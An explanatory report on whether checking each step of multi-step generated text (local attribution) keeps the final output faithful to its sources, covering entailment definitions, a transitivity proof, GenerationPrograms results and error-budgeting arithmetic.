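# Local and Transitive Attribution: Does Checking Each Step Keep Multi-Step Generated Text Faithful to Its Sources?

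## What local attribution is and what it is meant to guarantee

Local attribution is a requirement on AI systems that write a text in several steps, where each step works on text that an earlier step produced. *GenerationPrograms* (Wan, Hirsch et al., 2025) defines it as the requirement that each step's inputs entail its output, which means that whatever a step writes must follow from the text it was given. People who build such systems usually also want the finished text to stay faithful to its source documents. Local attribution is attractive because checking one step often means comparing a few sentences, while checking the finished text may mean searching hundreds of pages. It is less obvious than it seems whether checking each step ensures that the finished text is faithful.

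### Why systems write in several steps

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a source exceeds that limit, the builder has to cut it short or retrieve only parts of it, and either way information can be lost. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *VeriTrail*, give this as one reason why applications increasingly split the source or the task into parts and pass intermediate texts from one model call to the next. For instance, a system may summarise a book by summarising each passage, then summarising the summaries, and so on until it has a single page. The 22 books in their tests averaged 118,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and one of the processes they studied produced over 100,000 intermediate texts. They also point out that each added step is another chance to introduce an error that later steps pass on.

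Developers also split generation into steps because separate steps are easier to control. *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch et al., 2024) has a model select passages from the documents, group them into clusters, and then write one sentence per cluster. The selected passages double as citations, and because they are short, they cut the effort of fact-checking by more than half. The paper calls the resulting text "locally attributable", but it uses the term differently from this report, to mean that citations point to short spans instead of whole documents. A system could cite short spans throughout and still contain a step whose output is unfaithful to its inputs.

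*Summarization Programs* (Saha, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) represents the plan for a summary as nested function calls, like computer code. The plan uses three operations: paraphrase rewords a sentence, compression shortens one, and fusion merges two. The system writes the plan and then runs it. A reader can look up which sentences went into each operation, which helps trace errors that would be hard to trace if a model produced the summary in one go.

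Saha and colleagues draw each plan as a tree. The leaves are sentences from the source, the original text that the output is supposed to be based on, and the root is the final sentence. Each operation is a step, or module, that takes in text and outputs text. A chain is a set of steps in which some take earlier steps' outputs as inputs, even if it branches, and its trace is the record of which inputs went into each step. Metropolitansky and Larson use a more general graph, in which one intermediate text can be used to produce several later ones. They use "root nodes" for the source texts, which are the leaves in Saha and colleagues' tree.

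### An invented example

Suppose that a report on a medical trial contains two sentences. The trial is made up.

- S1: "The trial enrolled 412 adults with moderate asthma."
- S2: "Among the 96 patients who completed a year, attacks fell by 30 percent."

The program is compression(fusion(S1, S2)), which runs from the inside out:

```
        final sentence        (root)
              |
         compression
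              |
        fused sentence
              |
           fusion
          /      \
        S1        S2          (leaves)
```

Fusion might give: "The trial enrolled 412 adults with moderate asthma, and among the 96 patients who completed a year, attacks fell by 30 percent." Compression then has to shorten this. A good output would be:

"Of 412 adults with moderate asthma, 96 completed a year, and their attacks fell by 30 percent."

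A bad one drops "who completed a year", and the number 96 along with it:

"Among 412 adults with moderate asthma, attacks fell by 30 percent."

The bad sentence is shorter and reads better, but it extends the improvement to 316 people whom S2 doesn't cover, some of whom may have left the trial because they were getting worse. The fused sentence could be true while the bad sentence is false, so the compression step violates local attribution. Checking that step alone would catch the error without anyone having to reopen the trial report. It would also show where the error arose, since the fusion step was correct.

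Attribution is transitive when S1 and S2 support the final sentence through the fused sentence, as they do in the good output. In this program the compression step receives only the fused sentence, but a designer could also include S1 and S2 among its inputs. Giving the source sentences to a later step again is called re-grounding.

### Faithful to the source, true, and faithful in another sense

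A text is faithful if the source supports every claim in it, whether or not those claims are true. If the trial really enrolled 421 people and the report contains a misprint, the good output above is still faithful, even though it is false. If a step adds the true claim that asthma narrows the airways, the addition is unfaithful because neither S1 nor S2 supports it.

This distinction came up early in research on summaries. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked annotators to mark unsupported passages, or "hallucinations", in one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, some written by neural systems and some by the journalists themselves. More than 70 percent of the summaries contained hallucinations. Some misrepresented material from the article (intrinsic hallucinations) and others added material from outside it (extrinsic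 ones). Over 90 percent of the extrinsic ones were wrong, though rates for 2020 systems are a poor guide to current models. One of the correct ones was in a summary of an article about a London mayoral election. The article never mentions the year, but a model correctly wrote "2016", as did the journalist. Maynez and colleagues were willing to accept such additions if they made for better summaries, but noted that the field had no consensus on the point.

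According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), "hallucination" has since come to cover factually wrong output in general, with or without a source to compare it to. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) again separate faithfulness from factual correctness. An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains at least one claim that the reference text does not support. It fails on factual correctness if the reference contradicts one of its claims, or if it contains a specific claim, such as a date or a name, that is untrue. A correct answer therefore fails only on faithfulness when it includes a true detail that the reference lacks. They compared automatic labels with human judgments of correctness on 900 answers. Where the automatic labels came from a faithfulness test, most of the errors were correct answers marked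 as hallucinations.

Local attribution is about faithfulness only. It gives no protection against a source that is itself mistaken.

In AI research, "faithful" also describes a model's account of its own reasoning when that account reflects how the model reached its answer. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Saha and colleagues noted in 2022 that nothing explicitly ties these written steps to the answer, so the steps may not explain it. In their own work, they called modules "faithful" if they perform their intended operations, and used "factuality" for faithfulness to sources.

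Either property can hold without the other. A model could produce the good asthma sentence and then give a fictitious account of how it got there, or it could produce the bad one and accurately describe the steps that led to it. A trace helps somewhat with the second sense of the word because it records the inputs each step received, but it does not show what happened inside the step. For example, the paraphrase module that Saha and colleagues used often compressed its input as well.

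### Strict entailment and ordinary support

The definition of local attribution uses the word "entail", which has a strict meaning and a looser one. A strictly entails B if B is true in every situation in which A is true. The looser meaning is ordinary support, which holds if a careful reader of A would infer B. Annotators and checking software judge ordinary support in practice. Each relation holds for some pairs of texts for which the other does not, so ordinary support is not just a weaker form of strict entailment. The examples below come from *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018), a philosophical review of the concept.

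| A | B | Strict entailment? | Ordinary support? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are Algerians in Paris. | There are Algerians in France. | No: Paris could have belonged to another country. | Yes |
| Most of the passengers survived the crash. | Some of the passengers died. | No: "most" is still true if all survived. | Yes |
| Oswego is and is not the capital of New York. | El Paso is the capital of Texas. | Yes: A is never true, so B never fails while A holds. | No |
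| John entered a million-ticket raffle. | John lost the raffle. | No | Depends on the definition |

The asthma example already depends on the looser relation. S2 does not state that its 96 patients were among the 412 in S1. Any reader would assume so, because the sentences appear together in one report, but read strictly, S2 could describe a different study.

The looser notion can be traced to a 2005 contest run by the European research network PASCAL, in which programs had to decide whether one short text, T, entails another, H. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini gave the original definition in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005): T entails H if the meaning of H "can be inferred" from that of T, "as would typically be interpreted by people". They told annotators to accept inferences that were very probable but not certain.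 For example, one text mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The annotators marked the pair as an entailment, even though he could in theory have died of his wounds in 1994.

Under the better-known wording, T entails H if people who read T would typically conclude that H is "most likely true". This wording appeared later that year, when PASCAL invited entries for a second contest. NIST, the US standards agency, gives it as the standard definition in the guidelines for its *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011). Korman and colleagues object to "most likely" because it would make the raffle case an entailment. They propose that a typical reader must be justified in inferring H itself, not merely that H is probable.

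*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposes a similar test, in which a statement s is attributable to a cited source P if an ordinary hearer would, at some chosen level of confidence, affirm "According to P, s". In the paper's example, a passage gives George Harrison's date of birth as February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The passage never states his age, but a hearer can work out that, according to the passage, he was 25 when the album came out. The test deliberately leaves open whether the passage is right, so it measures faithfulness rather than truth. Of the two asthma sentences, only the good one passes.

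These definitions all rely on a reader's judgment, but they differ on what knowledge the reader may use. The PASCAL definitions assume common background knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France. Metropolitansky and Larson, whose system labels a claim "Fully Supported" when a careful reader would naturally infer it, rule out assumptions and outside knowledge. Taken literally, that rule would exclude the inference about the Algerians in France. Ordinary support is therefore more a family of standards than a single one, and two checks both called entailment may give different verdicts on the same pair of sentences.

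This matters for software because an entailment checker, a model that judges whether one text supports another, is trained on examples that people have labelled. Korman and colleagues point out that those people follow instructions based on definitions like PASCAL's. A checker's approval of a step is therefore evidence of ordinary support, though the word "entailment" might suggest something stronger.

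### The question and the competing answers

Suppose that every step in a chain satisfies local attribution. Is the final text then faithful to the source?

The simplest answer is that checking each step does keep the final text faithful to its sources. If S1 and S2 entail the fused sentence, and the fused sentence entails the final one, then S1 and S2 entail the final one. The same reasoning applies to a chain of any length.

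Practically minded critics accept that reasoning but doubt that real systems meet its condition. Steps sometimes fail, and small error rates add up over a long chain. On this view, a builder has to decide in advance how much error each step may contribute.

Each step may meet the ordinary standard of support that people and checkers apply, yet the final text may claim something that no careful reader would infer from the source.

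Others worry about omissions. Entailment only restricts what a text may add, so a sentence can be fully supported by its source and still leave out the fact its reader most needed.

A final text can be faithful to its sources even if its list of citations is wrong. For instance, a later step may remove everything that one of the original sentences contributed, while the list still includes that sentence. The citations may therefore need a separate check, even when the chain of support is intact.

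## The case that checked steps add up to a faithful chain

Strict entailment is provably transitive, so if a source entails the first step of a chain and each step entails the next, the source entails the last step, however long the chain is. Wan and colleagues rely on this idea in GenerationPrograms, where one operation can take another's output as its input. They claim that local attribution preserves "transitive attribution integrity" in such programs. The proof of transitivity is short, and it shows what a system has to get right before the guarantee applies.

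### The cut rule

Write Γ for a set of sentences, and Γ ⊨ B for "the sentences in Γ together strictly entail B". Logicians call the rule that chains entailments together the cut rule:

If Γ₁ ⊨ B, and Γ₂ together with B ⊨ C, then Γ₁ together with Γ₂ ⊨ C.

The intermediate sentence B does not appear in the result. The rule holds because in any situation where every sentence in Γ₁ and Γ₂ is true, B and C are true too. Γ₁ entails B, so B is true. Γ₂ and B together entail C, so C is also true.

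The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* states a version of the rule for formal derivations as a theorem, and notes that it fits the way mathematicians establish a lemma and then use it later at will. In a chain of text operations, the intermediate text serves as the lemma. Once someone has checked that it follows from the source, later steps can build on it without returning to the source. The same entry also proves weakening, the rule that adding premises never destroys an entailment. Weakening matters when branches of a tree merge, because the merged text rests on more sentences than either branch did.

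In the simplest case of cut, each stage is a single sentence, and if A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C. Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021), in *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, call this a basic property of formal logic. In their example, "Jo knows that Ann and Bob left" entails that Ann and Bob left, which entails that Bob left, so the first sentence entails the last. The first step fails if "knows" is changed to "hopes", and the second fails if "and" is changed to "or".

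In *Must Good Reasoning Satisfy Cumulative Transitivity?*, Nair distinguishes plain transitivity from cumulative transitivity (CUT). Suppose that Γ supports every sentence in a set Δ. Plain transitivity means that if Δ alone supports C, then Γ supports C. Cumulative transitivity means that if Γ and Δ together support C, then Γ supports C. Plain transitivity fits a chain whose last step receives only the intermediate text, while cumulative transitivity fits re-grounding, where the last step also receives the source. Strict entailment in classical logic has both properties, so the guarantee is the same whether or not the last step receives the source again. Under looser kinds of inference, one property can hold without the other. Even cumulative transitivity fails in a few unusual logics (Nair mentions one account of vagueness and one of truth).

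### The proof for a whole tree

In a tree of text operations, the children of a sentence are the inputs to the step that wrote it. A leaf has height 0, and any other sentence has a height one greater than that of its highest child. Let L(v) be the set of leaves below a sentence v, or {v} if v is a leaf.

Claim: if every step passes local attribution, then L(v) ⊨ v for every sentence v in the tree.

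- Height 0: v is a leaf, so L(v) contains only v, and every sentence entails itself.
- Height h, where h is at least 1: assume that the claim holds for all smaller heights, and let u₁, …, uₖ be the children of v. Each child has a height below h, so L(uᵢ) ⊨ uᵢ. L(v) contains all the leaves below every child, so by weakening L(v) ⊨ uᵢ for each of them. Local attribution means that u₁, …, uₖ together ⊨ v. Applying the cut rule once for each child replaces the children with leaves, and the result is L(v) ⊨ v.

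By induction, the claim holds at every height, including the root's. The leaves are a few of the source's sentences, but adding premises preserves entailment (the weakening rule), so the whole source also entails the root.

Logicians use the same method to prove that a formal system is sound, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. *Soundness for Derivations Informal Introduction*, from an open LibreTexts textbook, explains that each rule turns true sentences into true sentences, so a derivation that applies one rule after another does too.

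The argument holds for a tree of any size. A root at height 50 is as safe as a root at height 1, because a step that passes loses no truth, so no loss can accumulate. The proof would cover even the process with over 100,000 intermediate texts that Metropolitansky and Larson studied. It also covers their graphs, in which one intermediate text can feed several later ones, as long as no text is among its own inputs, directly or through other texts. In a loop, two sentences could support each other without any support from the source.

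A finished answer usually has several sentences, each with its own tree. If the source entails each sentence, it entails all of them together, but not necessarily what a reader might infer from their order.

### The proof applied to the asthma trial

In the program compression(fusion(S1, S2)), S1 and S2 have height 0, the fused sentence has height 1 and the final sentence has height 2. The fused sentence only joins S1 and S2 with "and", so the fusion step passes under the strictest reading.

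The compression step is harder. The good output was "Of 412 adults with moderate asthma, 96 completed a year, and their attacks fell by 30 percent." It places the 96 patients among the 412. The fused sentence suggests this but does not state it, and the same is true of S1 and S2. Strictly, then, the step fails, and the proof doesn't apply even to this output, which looked unobjectionable.

One more sentence from the source would repair it. Suppose that the trial report also contains this:

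- S3: "The 96 patients who completed a year were all among the 412 adults enrolled."

If the last step receives S3 along with the fused sentence, it passes. The cut rule then applies exactly as written above, with S1 and S2 as Γ₁, the fused sentence as B, S3 as Γ₂ and the final sentence as C. So S1, S2 and S3 entail the final sentence. (The last step now merges two sentences, which makes it a fusion instead of a compression.)

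The bad output, "Among 412 adults with moderate asthma, attacks fell by 30 percent," cannot be repaired this way. An entailment fails if the premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose that, compared with the year before the trial, average attacks per person fell from ten to seven among the 96 participants who stayed and rose from ten to twelve among the other 316. S1, S2 and S3 are then all true, but attacks across the whole group rose by about 8 percent.

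### What the proof assumes

Every step has to satisfy the same truth-preserving relation. The fused sentence can stand in for S1 and S2 at the next step only because it is true in every situation in which they are both true. If a careful reader would merely infer it, it may be false in some situations where S1 and S2 are true, and no later step in the proof can exclude those situations. Similarly, if the check on the fusion step allows background knowledge and the check on the compression step does not, the final sentence still rests on background knowledge. A builder also cannot assume that a model's verdicts are transitive just because entailment is. Yanaka and colleagues trained language models of the time on both links of chains like the one about Jo, and the models did not consistently get the combined inference right.

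The guarantee holds only if every step between the leaves and the root passes. One failure removes it for all the sentences above that step in the tree, but not for sentences in other trees. The final sentence may still be faithful. For example, if the fusion step wrongly adds that the trial took place in Norway and the compression step then drops that detail, the error doesn't reach the output. Saha and colleagues cite earlier research in which modules with incorrect intermediate outputs still led to correct final ones. Local attribution at every step is therefore sufficient for faithfulness but not necessary, and discarding every output with a failed step will throw away some faithful ones.

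The leaves have to be exact copies of source sentences. If a model retypes a source sentence and writes 421 instead of 412, every later step can pass its check, and the final sentence can follow from its leaves, even though it has the wrong number. A system can avoid this by having the model refer to sentences by number and using ordinary software to fetch the text.

A step may use only its inputs, which rules out even true facts that the model learned in training. Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, made background knowledge explicit. Their annotators built 1,840 trees explaining the answers to school science questions, in which each sentence had to follow from its immediate children. A tree was supposed to include everything a young child would need to know, and annotators could add facts missing from the supplied list. For example, to conclude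 that a mirror reflects light from the premise that reflective objects do, a tree also needs "a mirror is a kind of reflective object" as a leaf. This suits science explanations, which aim to show why something is true. When the aim is faithfulness to a document, a tree with an added leaf shows only that the final sentence follows from the document plus the added fact. Dalvi and colleagues also judged each step by what a person would typically infer, so the strict proof doesn't automatically cover their trees.

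Finally, sentences have to keep their meaning when a system moves them. In the formal language of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, each formula has exactly one reading, and swapping two names for the same person never changes whether a sentence is true. English sentences can have more than one reading, and swapping names can change whether they are true, since someone can know that Harry is wicked without knowing that Donald is, even if Harry and Donald are the same man.

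Many sentences in ordinary documents depend on their neighbours. In an article about religious education that Wan and colleagues use as an example, one sentence begins "You can help students apply these skills", where "these skills" refers to the sentence before. An operation that receives only the later sentence can't identify the skills. Missing context can also make the output unfaithful, which is worse than making it vague. Suppose an article reads: "Critics of the trial make a serious allegation. The investigators hid two deaths." A system that copies the second sentence word for word and then paraphrases it accurately will pass every check, but its output will state as fact what the article reports as an allegation. The article as a whole doesn't entail its own second sentence, because the article never asserts that claim.

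Wan and colleagues suggest adding a decontextualisation module, which rewrites a sentence so that it makes sense alone. The module would satisfy local attribution only if its inputs included the neighbouring sentences, which supply the missing information.

### How GenerationPrograms works

In GenerationPrograms, a language model first reads a question and a document with numbered sentences. It then writes a program rather than the answer itself, with one line of Python-style function calls for each sentence of the answer. The prompt for question answering offers paraphrase, compression and fusion, the operations that Saha and colleagues used, except that fusion can merge more than two sentences. The wider framework also supports extraction, which copies sentences unchanged and so can hardly violate local attribution.

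Software then checks that the program is well formed, fetches the numbered sentences and runs the calls. Each module is a language model with a short prompt. The compression prompt, for instance, is an instruction to shorten a sentence while keeping its meaning. A module receives its input sentences and an optional instruction from the program, but not the rest of the document. An argument can be a sentence number or another call, which allows programs such as compression(fusion(S1, S2)). To produce citations, the system collects the sentence numbers at the leaves of the trace, so the final asthma sentence would cite S1 and S2.

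This design meets some of the proof's conditions by construction. The model that plans the answer never retypes a source sentence, so the leaves are exact copies. A module doesn't receive the rest of the document, so it can't take a stray claim directly from there. The optional instruction could introduce one, because the model that writes it has read everything. But Wan and colleagues check a module's output against its input sentences without the instruction, so a claim that came only from the instruction should fail.

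Whether a module keeps to its inputs depends on how well it performs. In the religious education example, according to one source sentence, texts from different religions can help students learn "when shared in context for the development and advancement of societies". The program specifies a paraphrase that emphasises the educational benefits, and the resulting sentence is that such texts can enhance learning "by providing context for the development and progress of societies". The paraphrase turns a condition on when the texts help into an explanation of how they help. The source sentence does not strictly entail this, though many readers would accept it.

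The two main forerunners of GenerationPrograms are the entailment trees of Dalvi and colleagues and the Summarization Programs of Saha and colleagues. GenerationPrograms differs from Summarization Programs mainly in that it needs no specially trained modules and lets the planner instruct each module in plain English. *GenProve*, a later paper by Wei, Wang and colleagues, has models record the provenance of each sentence as they write, partly because existing citations don't distinguish direct quotation from complex reasoning.

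### What Wan and colleagues measured

They tested the system with OpenAI's GPT-4o on two sets of questions that call for long answers. ASQA has 948 questions with about 1,000 tokens of source text each, and LFQA has 45 questions with about 9,100 tokens each. In the baseline, ALCE, the model writes its answer and citations in one pass. AutoAIS, an entailment checker, checked whether the cited sentences supported each sentence of the answer. Attribution F1 combines recall, the share of answer sentences that their citations support, with precision, which falls when citations are unnecessary.

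| | ASQA | LFQA |
|---|---|---|
| ALCE, attribution F1 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| ALCE, best of five answers | 77.9 | 69.3 |
| GenerationPrograms, attribution F1 | 79.4 | 82.8 |
| GenerationPrograms with refinement | 83.4 | 85.5 |
| Module outputs that passed | 85.8% | 95.5% |
| Module outputs that passed after refinement | 87.7% | 97.2% |

GenerationPrograms beats the plain baseline by 25 points on ASQA and 29 on LFQA. Some of this advantage probably comes from the format rather than from better writing, because a program can't write a sentence without naming inputs it can cite. In a related test with citations to whole documents, ALCE left about 26 percent of its sentences on ASQA and 40 percent on LFQA without any citation, while GenerationPrograms left none.

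The second row of the table shows ALCE's results when Wan and colleagues had it write five complete answers and kept the one that AutoAIS scored highest. Its F1 on ASQA rose to within two points of GenerationPrograms without refinement, but on LFQA, where the sources are much longer, a gap of more than 13 points remained. So sampling and selecting whole answers can recover most of the benefit when sources are short, but not when they are long. The ranking was the same when Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, replaced GPT-4o, with GenerationPrograms scoring 68.9 against 56.2 on ASQA and 86.3 against 52.4 on LFQA.

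GenerationPrograms improved attribution, probably without a serious loss of correctness on LFQA, although it scored lower than ALCE on two text-matching measures. On ASQA, it scored 41.0 for correctness against ALCE's 44.0, by a measure that looks for exact matches with expected answers. On LFQA, it scored 32.3 against 39.9 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer. Wan and colleagues attribute the drop to style, since their system writes longer answers and doesn't imitate the reference format. Two further tests on LFQA support this explanation. A language model acting as judge rated the two systems almost equally, at 86.7 and 87.5. In a small human evaluation, two people compared 25 answers from each system with the reference answers and gave GenerationPrograms the higher average, 4.3 out of 5 against 3.8.

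The bottom two rows of the table bear most directly on the proof, because they show how often single steps satisfied local attribution. Before refinement, about one module output in seven failed on ASQA and about one in 22 on LFQA. The rates also varied by operation:

| Operation | Share of calls, ASQA | Passed, ASQA | Share of calls, LFQA | Passed, LFQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion | 38.3% | 90.4% | 76.8% | 96.3% |
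| Compression | 53.0% | 85.0% | 16.4% | 91.7% |
| Paraphrase | 8.7% | 82.8% | 6.8% | 93.1% |

On these figures, compression accounts for roughly three fifths of the failures on ASQA, mainly because the programs there use it so often. Fusion passed most often on both datasets, which is surprising because two experts who checked 107 operations for Saha and colleagues found unsupported content in about 20 percent of fusions, 4 percent of paraphrases and no compressions. Saha and colleagues' older system used much smaller models trained for each task, and people judged its output instead of a checker. Either difference could explain the reversal. It would be unwise to assume that any of these operations is generally safe and leave it unchecked.

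### Repairing the steps that fail

Because the trace records every step, a system can repair one step without rewriting the whole answer. In the refinement loop that Wan and colleagues tested, AutoAIS checks each module's output against its inputs. If an output fails, the module generates five new versions, and the system keeps the first one that passes. If none passes, the system keeps the first of the five.

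The refinement loop adds little time. On LFQA, only 4.5 percent of module outputs needed refinement, and the loop raised GenerationPrograms' average time per question from 12.7 to 14.5 seconds. Sampling five complete answers with ALCE raised its time from 3.7 to 30 seconds. GenerationPrograms is slower than ALCE when neither is refined, but about twice as fast when both are.

The loop repairs fewer steps than its effect on F1 might suggest. On LFQA it cut the failure rate from 4.5 to 2.8 percent, fixing a little over a third of the failures. On ASQA it cut the rate from 14.2 to 12.3 percent, fixing only about one in eight. If failures were mostly random, five new attempts would usually produce a version that passes, so many of the ASQA failures seem to have a lasting cause. Some inputs may be hard to rework faithfully, some instructions may require information the inputs lack, or AutoAIS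 may keep rejecting acceptable outputs. AutoAIS also both selects the new versions and scores the results, so part of the measured gain may reflect its biases.

The loop raises the share of steps that satisfy the proof's condition but doesn't enforce the condition, because a rejected output can still go through. To get the guarantee, a builder would need a different rule for when all five versions fail, such as copying the source sentence unchanged or leaving the sentence out.

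### What the results show about nested programs

The proof matters only for programs with at least two levels. A program with a single call, such as fusion(S6, S7), takes source sentences as input and outputs the final sentence, so checking that one step already checks the final sentence against the source.

GenerationPrograms allows nested calls, but none of the six calls in the two worked examples in the paper's appendix contains another call. Wan and colleagues report results by dataset, model and type of module, but not by depth of nesting. They therefore argue for their claim about transitive attribution in nested programs but do not measure it. They measure how well single steps keep to their inputs, which tests only the theorem's premise.

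Their figures hint that most programs were shallow, but don't establish it. If every program were a single call, the share of module outputs that pass and the attribution recall of the final sentences would be nearly the same measurement, apart from differences in averaging. Before refinement, the two were 85.8 and 85.3 percent on ASQA, and 95.5 and 93.7 percent on LFQA. They could also be this close if deeper programs were common and lost little support along the way.

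A direct test would be easy to run on the same traces. It would take only the final sentences whose steps had all passed, group them by height, and check each one against its leaves. With strict entailment and a perfect checker, every sentence would pass, whatever its height. If the pass rate fell as height rose, either the checker was making mistakes or the relation it was judging is not transitive.

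GenerationPrograms can also take a finished answer and find a program that could have produced it. Used this way, it identified the right source sentences far better than other methods, with a citation F1 of 47.4 against 7.8 for the next best, which simply asked a model for the citations. But the guarantee then covers the program's output, which can differ from the original answer. In one example, the original answer says that the Ohio River runs for 981 miles and drains into the Mississippi at Cairo, Illinois. The recovered program's output also calls the river the Mississippi's largest tributary and places it on the boundary between two regions. If every step of the program passes, the source entails this output, but whether it entails the original answer still has to be checked.

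The closest thing to evidence on nested programs comes from Saha and colleagues, who built their training programs from trees up to two levels high. Their program-writing models scored about 57 and 56 on an automatic measure of factuality, while two models that write a summary in one go scored 59. They suggest the difference may come from a "cascading effect" of composing one operation with another. But their fusion module added unsupported content about a fifth of the time, so their system was far from passing every step, and the lower score is compatible with the theorem.

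## The view that small errors add up and must be budgeted

Real systems let some failures through. AutoAIS still rejected 2.8 percent of the refined module outputs that Wan and colleagues tested on LFQA. A moderate version of the argument for local attribution allows for this by claiming that the final sentence is faithful to its sources unless some step beneath it failed, and that this failure has some chance of happening. On this view, the builder budgets for error by deciding how much risk the finished text may carry, then dividing that risk among the steps.

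### Adding and multiplying failure rates

Suppose that a sentence rests on n steps, including the one that wrote it, and that step i fails with probability pᵢ. If every step passes, the sentence is faithful, so it can be unfaithful only if at least one step fails:

P(unfaithful) ≤ P(at least one step fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The second inequality is the union bound. If a program has two steps and each fails in 28 of 1,000 runs, at most 28 + 28 = 56 runs contain a failure. If both steps fail in the same run, the sum counts that run twice, so the true number is lower. The bound therefore holds however the failures are related.

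If the failures are independent, so that one step's failure makes another's no more or less likely, the product rule gives an exact figure:

P(every step passes) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With a failure rate of 2.8 percent per step, the chance that at least one step fails is:

| How failures are related | 3 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| They always occur together | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| They are independent (product rule) | 8.2% | 43.3% |
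| They never occur together (union bound) | 8.4% | 56.0% |

For three steps, assuming that steps fail independently hardly changes the estimate, because the product rule and the union bound nearly agree. For 20 steps, the chance of at least one failure could be anywhere from 2.8 to 56 percent, and the failure rate per step doesn't determine where a system falls in that range. At 36 steps, the union bound exceeds 100 percent, so it no longer limits the chance of failure.

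All these figures depend on AutoAIS's count of 2.8 percent, which may include false alarms and leaves out any failures AutoAIS missed. They also depend on the first inequality, which assumes strict entailment. Under ordinary support, a final sentence can lose its support even if no step erred, and the sum doesn't include that loss.

The n in these formulas is the number of steps, not the height of the tree. Merging 21 sentences into one, two at a time, takes 20 fusions in any order, because each fusion reduces the number of sentences by one. A builder could add one sentence at a time, which gives a tree of height 20, or merge them in pairs, which gives a tree of height 5. The flatter tree handles each fact fewer times, but its root still rests on 20 steps, and at equal failure rates the bound is the same. (One fusion of all 21 sentences would count as a single step, but nobody should expect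 it to fail as rarely as a fusion of two.)

The same sum applies to a whole answer. In an answer of five sentences with four steps each, a single sentence has at most an 11.2 percent chance of being unfaithful, but the chance that the answer contains at least one unfaithful sentence may be as high as 56 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent, a builder would need an average failure rate of 0.25 percent per step, about an eleventh of the rate on LFQA. If steps fail independently, the required rate rises only to 0.26 percent. A builder can allow more error in difficult operations and less in easy ones, or remove steps altogether.

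### Adams's theorem

Logicians have a matching result about premises. The conclusion of a valid argument is never more uncertain than the sum of its premises' uncertainties, where a sentence's uncertainty is one minus its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) presents this theorem from the work of the philosopher Ernest Adams, though Suppes first proved it in 1966. It holds because a valid argument can have a false conclusion only if at least one premise is false, and the union bound limits the probability of that.

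In a chain of n steps, each premise is the claim that one step's output follows from its inputs. Together, the n premises imply that the final sentence follows from its sources, so the uncertainty about whether it does can't exceed the sum of the uncertainties about the steps. A reader who also wants to know whether the final sentence is true has to add the uncertainty of each source sentence.

No general theorem can give a tighter bound than this sum. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to the sum, as long as the sum is no more than 1. Adams and Levine concluded from this in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences* (1975) that someone whose premises each have an uncertainty of ε must either use fewer than about 1/ε of them or build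 in redundancy, so that the conclusion doesn't depend on every premise.

Their example is a telephone survey of 1,000 people, 629 of whom say they are Democrats. "Exactly 629 are Democrats" follows from the 1,000 reports but depends on all of them being right. If each report has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the uncertainties sum to 10, so the bound gives no assurance. "At least 600 are Democrats" is much safer because it stays true even if up to 29 of the 629 reports are wrong.

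A refined version of the theorem measures this safety by weighting each premise by how essential it is. A premise's weight is 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest set of premises that includes it and whose removal breaks the argument, counting only sets in which every member is needed to break it. Irrelevant premises have a weight of zero. In the survey, removing 30 of the 629 reports breaks the argument for "at least 600" and removing 29 doesn't, so each report has a weight of 1/30. The conclusion's uncertainty is then at most 629 × 0.01 ÷ 30, or about 21 percent.

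The same applies to generated text. A summary that says "most of the trials found an improvement" may still be true if the system misread several trials, but a single misreading could make "17 of the 24 trials found an improvement" false. Someone building a long chain can therefore reduce this risk by having the system write less exact sentences, although some readers will need the exact number.

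If errors in the survey were independent, the chance of 30 or more among the 629 reports would be less than one in a billion, compared with the bound of 21 percent. Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption that needs its own evidence. They call an inference "deceptively deductive" if it looks like pure logic but is justified only by such an assumption. A builder who multiplies pass rates along a chain also assumes independence.

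### The preface paradox and fusion

In the preface paradox, an author believes every claim in a new book, having checked each one. But readers have found mistakes in all the author's earlier books, so the author admits in the preface that this one must contain mistakes too. Each of these beliefs seems reasonable, yet they can't all be true. Philosophers disagree about what the author should believe, but simple arithmetic supports the admission. If a book contains 300 independent claims and each is 99 percent likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is about 5 percent.

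Fusion creates the same situation because it turns separate sentences into a conjunction. Suppose a builder accepts any sentence that is at least 95 percent likely to be faithful, and a fusion step merges ten intermediate sentences that barely qualify. Even if the fusion is flawless, the result is wholly faithful only if all ten sentences are. The probability of that is about 60 percent if their errors are independent and may be as low as 50 percent if they are not. The fusion step still passes its local check because it added nothing to its inputs. To detect the problem, the builder has to carry each sentence's accumulated risk forward.

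Fusing exact copies of source sentences avoids this, since a copy is faithful as long as it keeps its meaning outside its original context. The order of operations can therefore change the bound. Paraphrasing two source sentences and then fusing them takes three steps, while fusing them first and paraphrasing the result takes two. At 2.8 percent per step, the bound falls from 8.4 to 5.6 percent.

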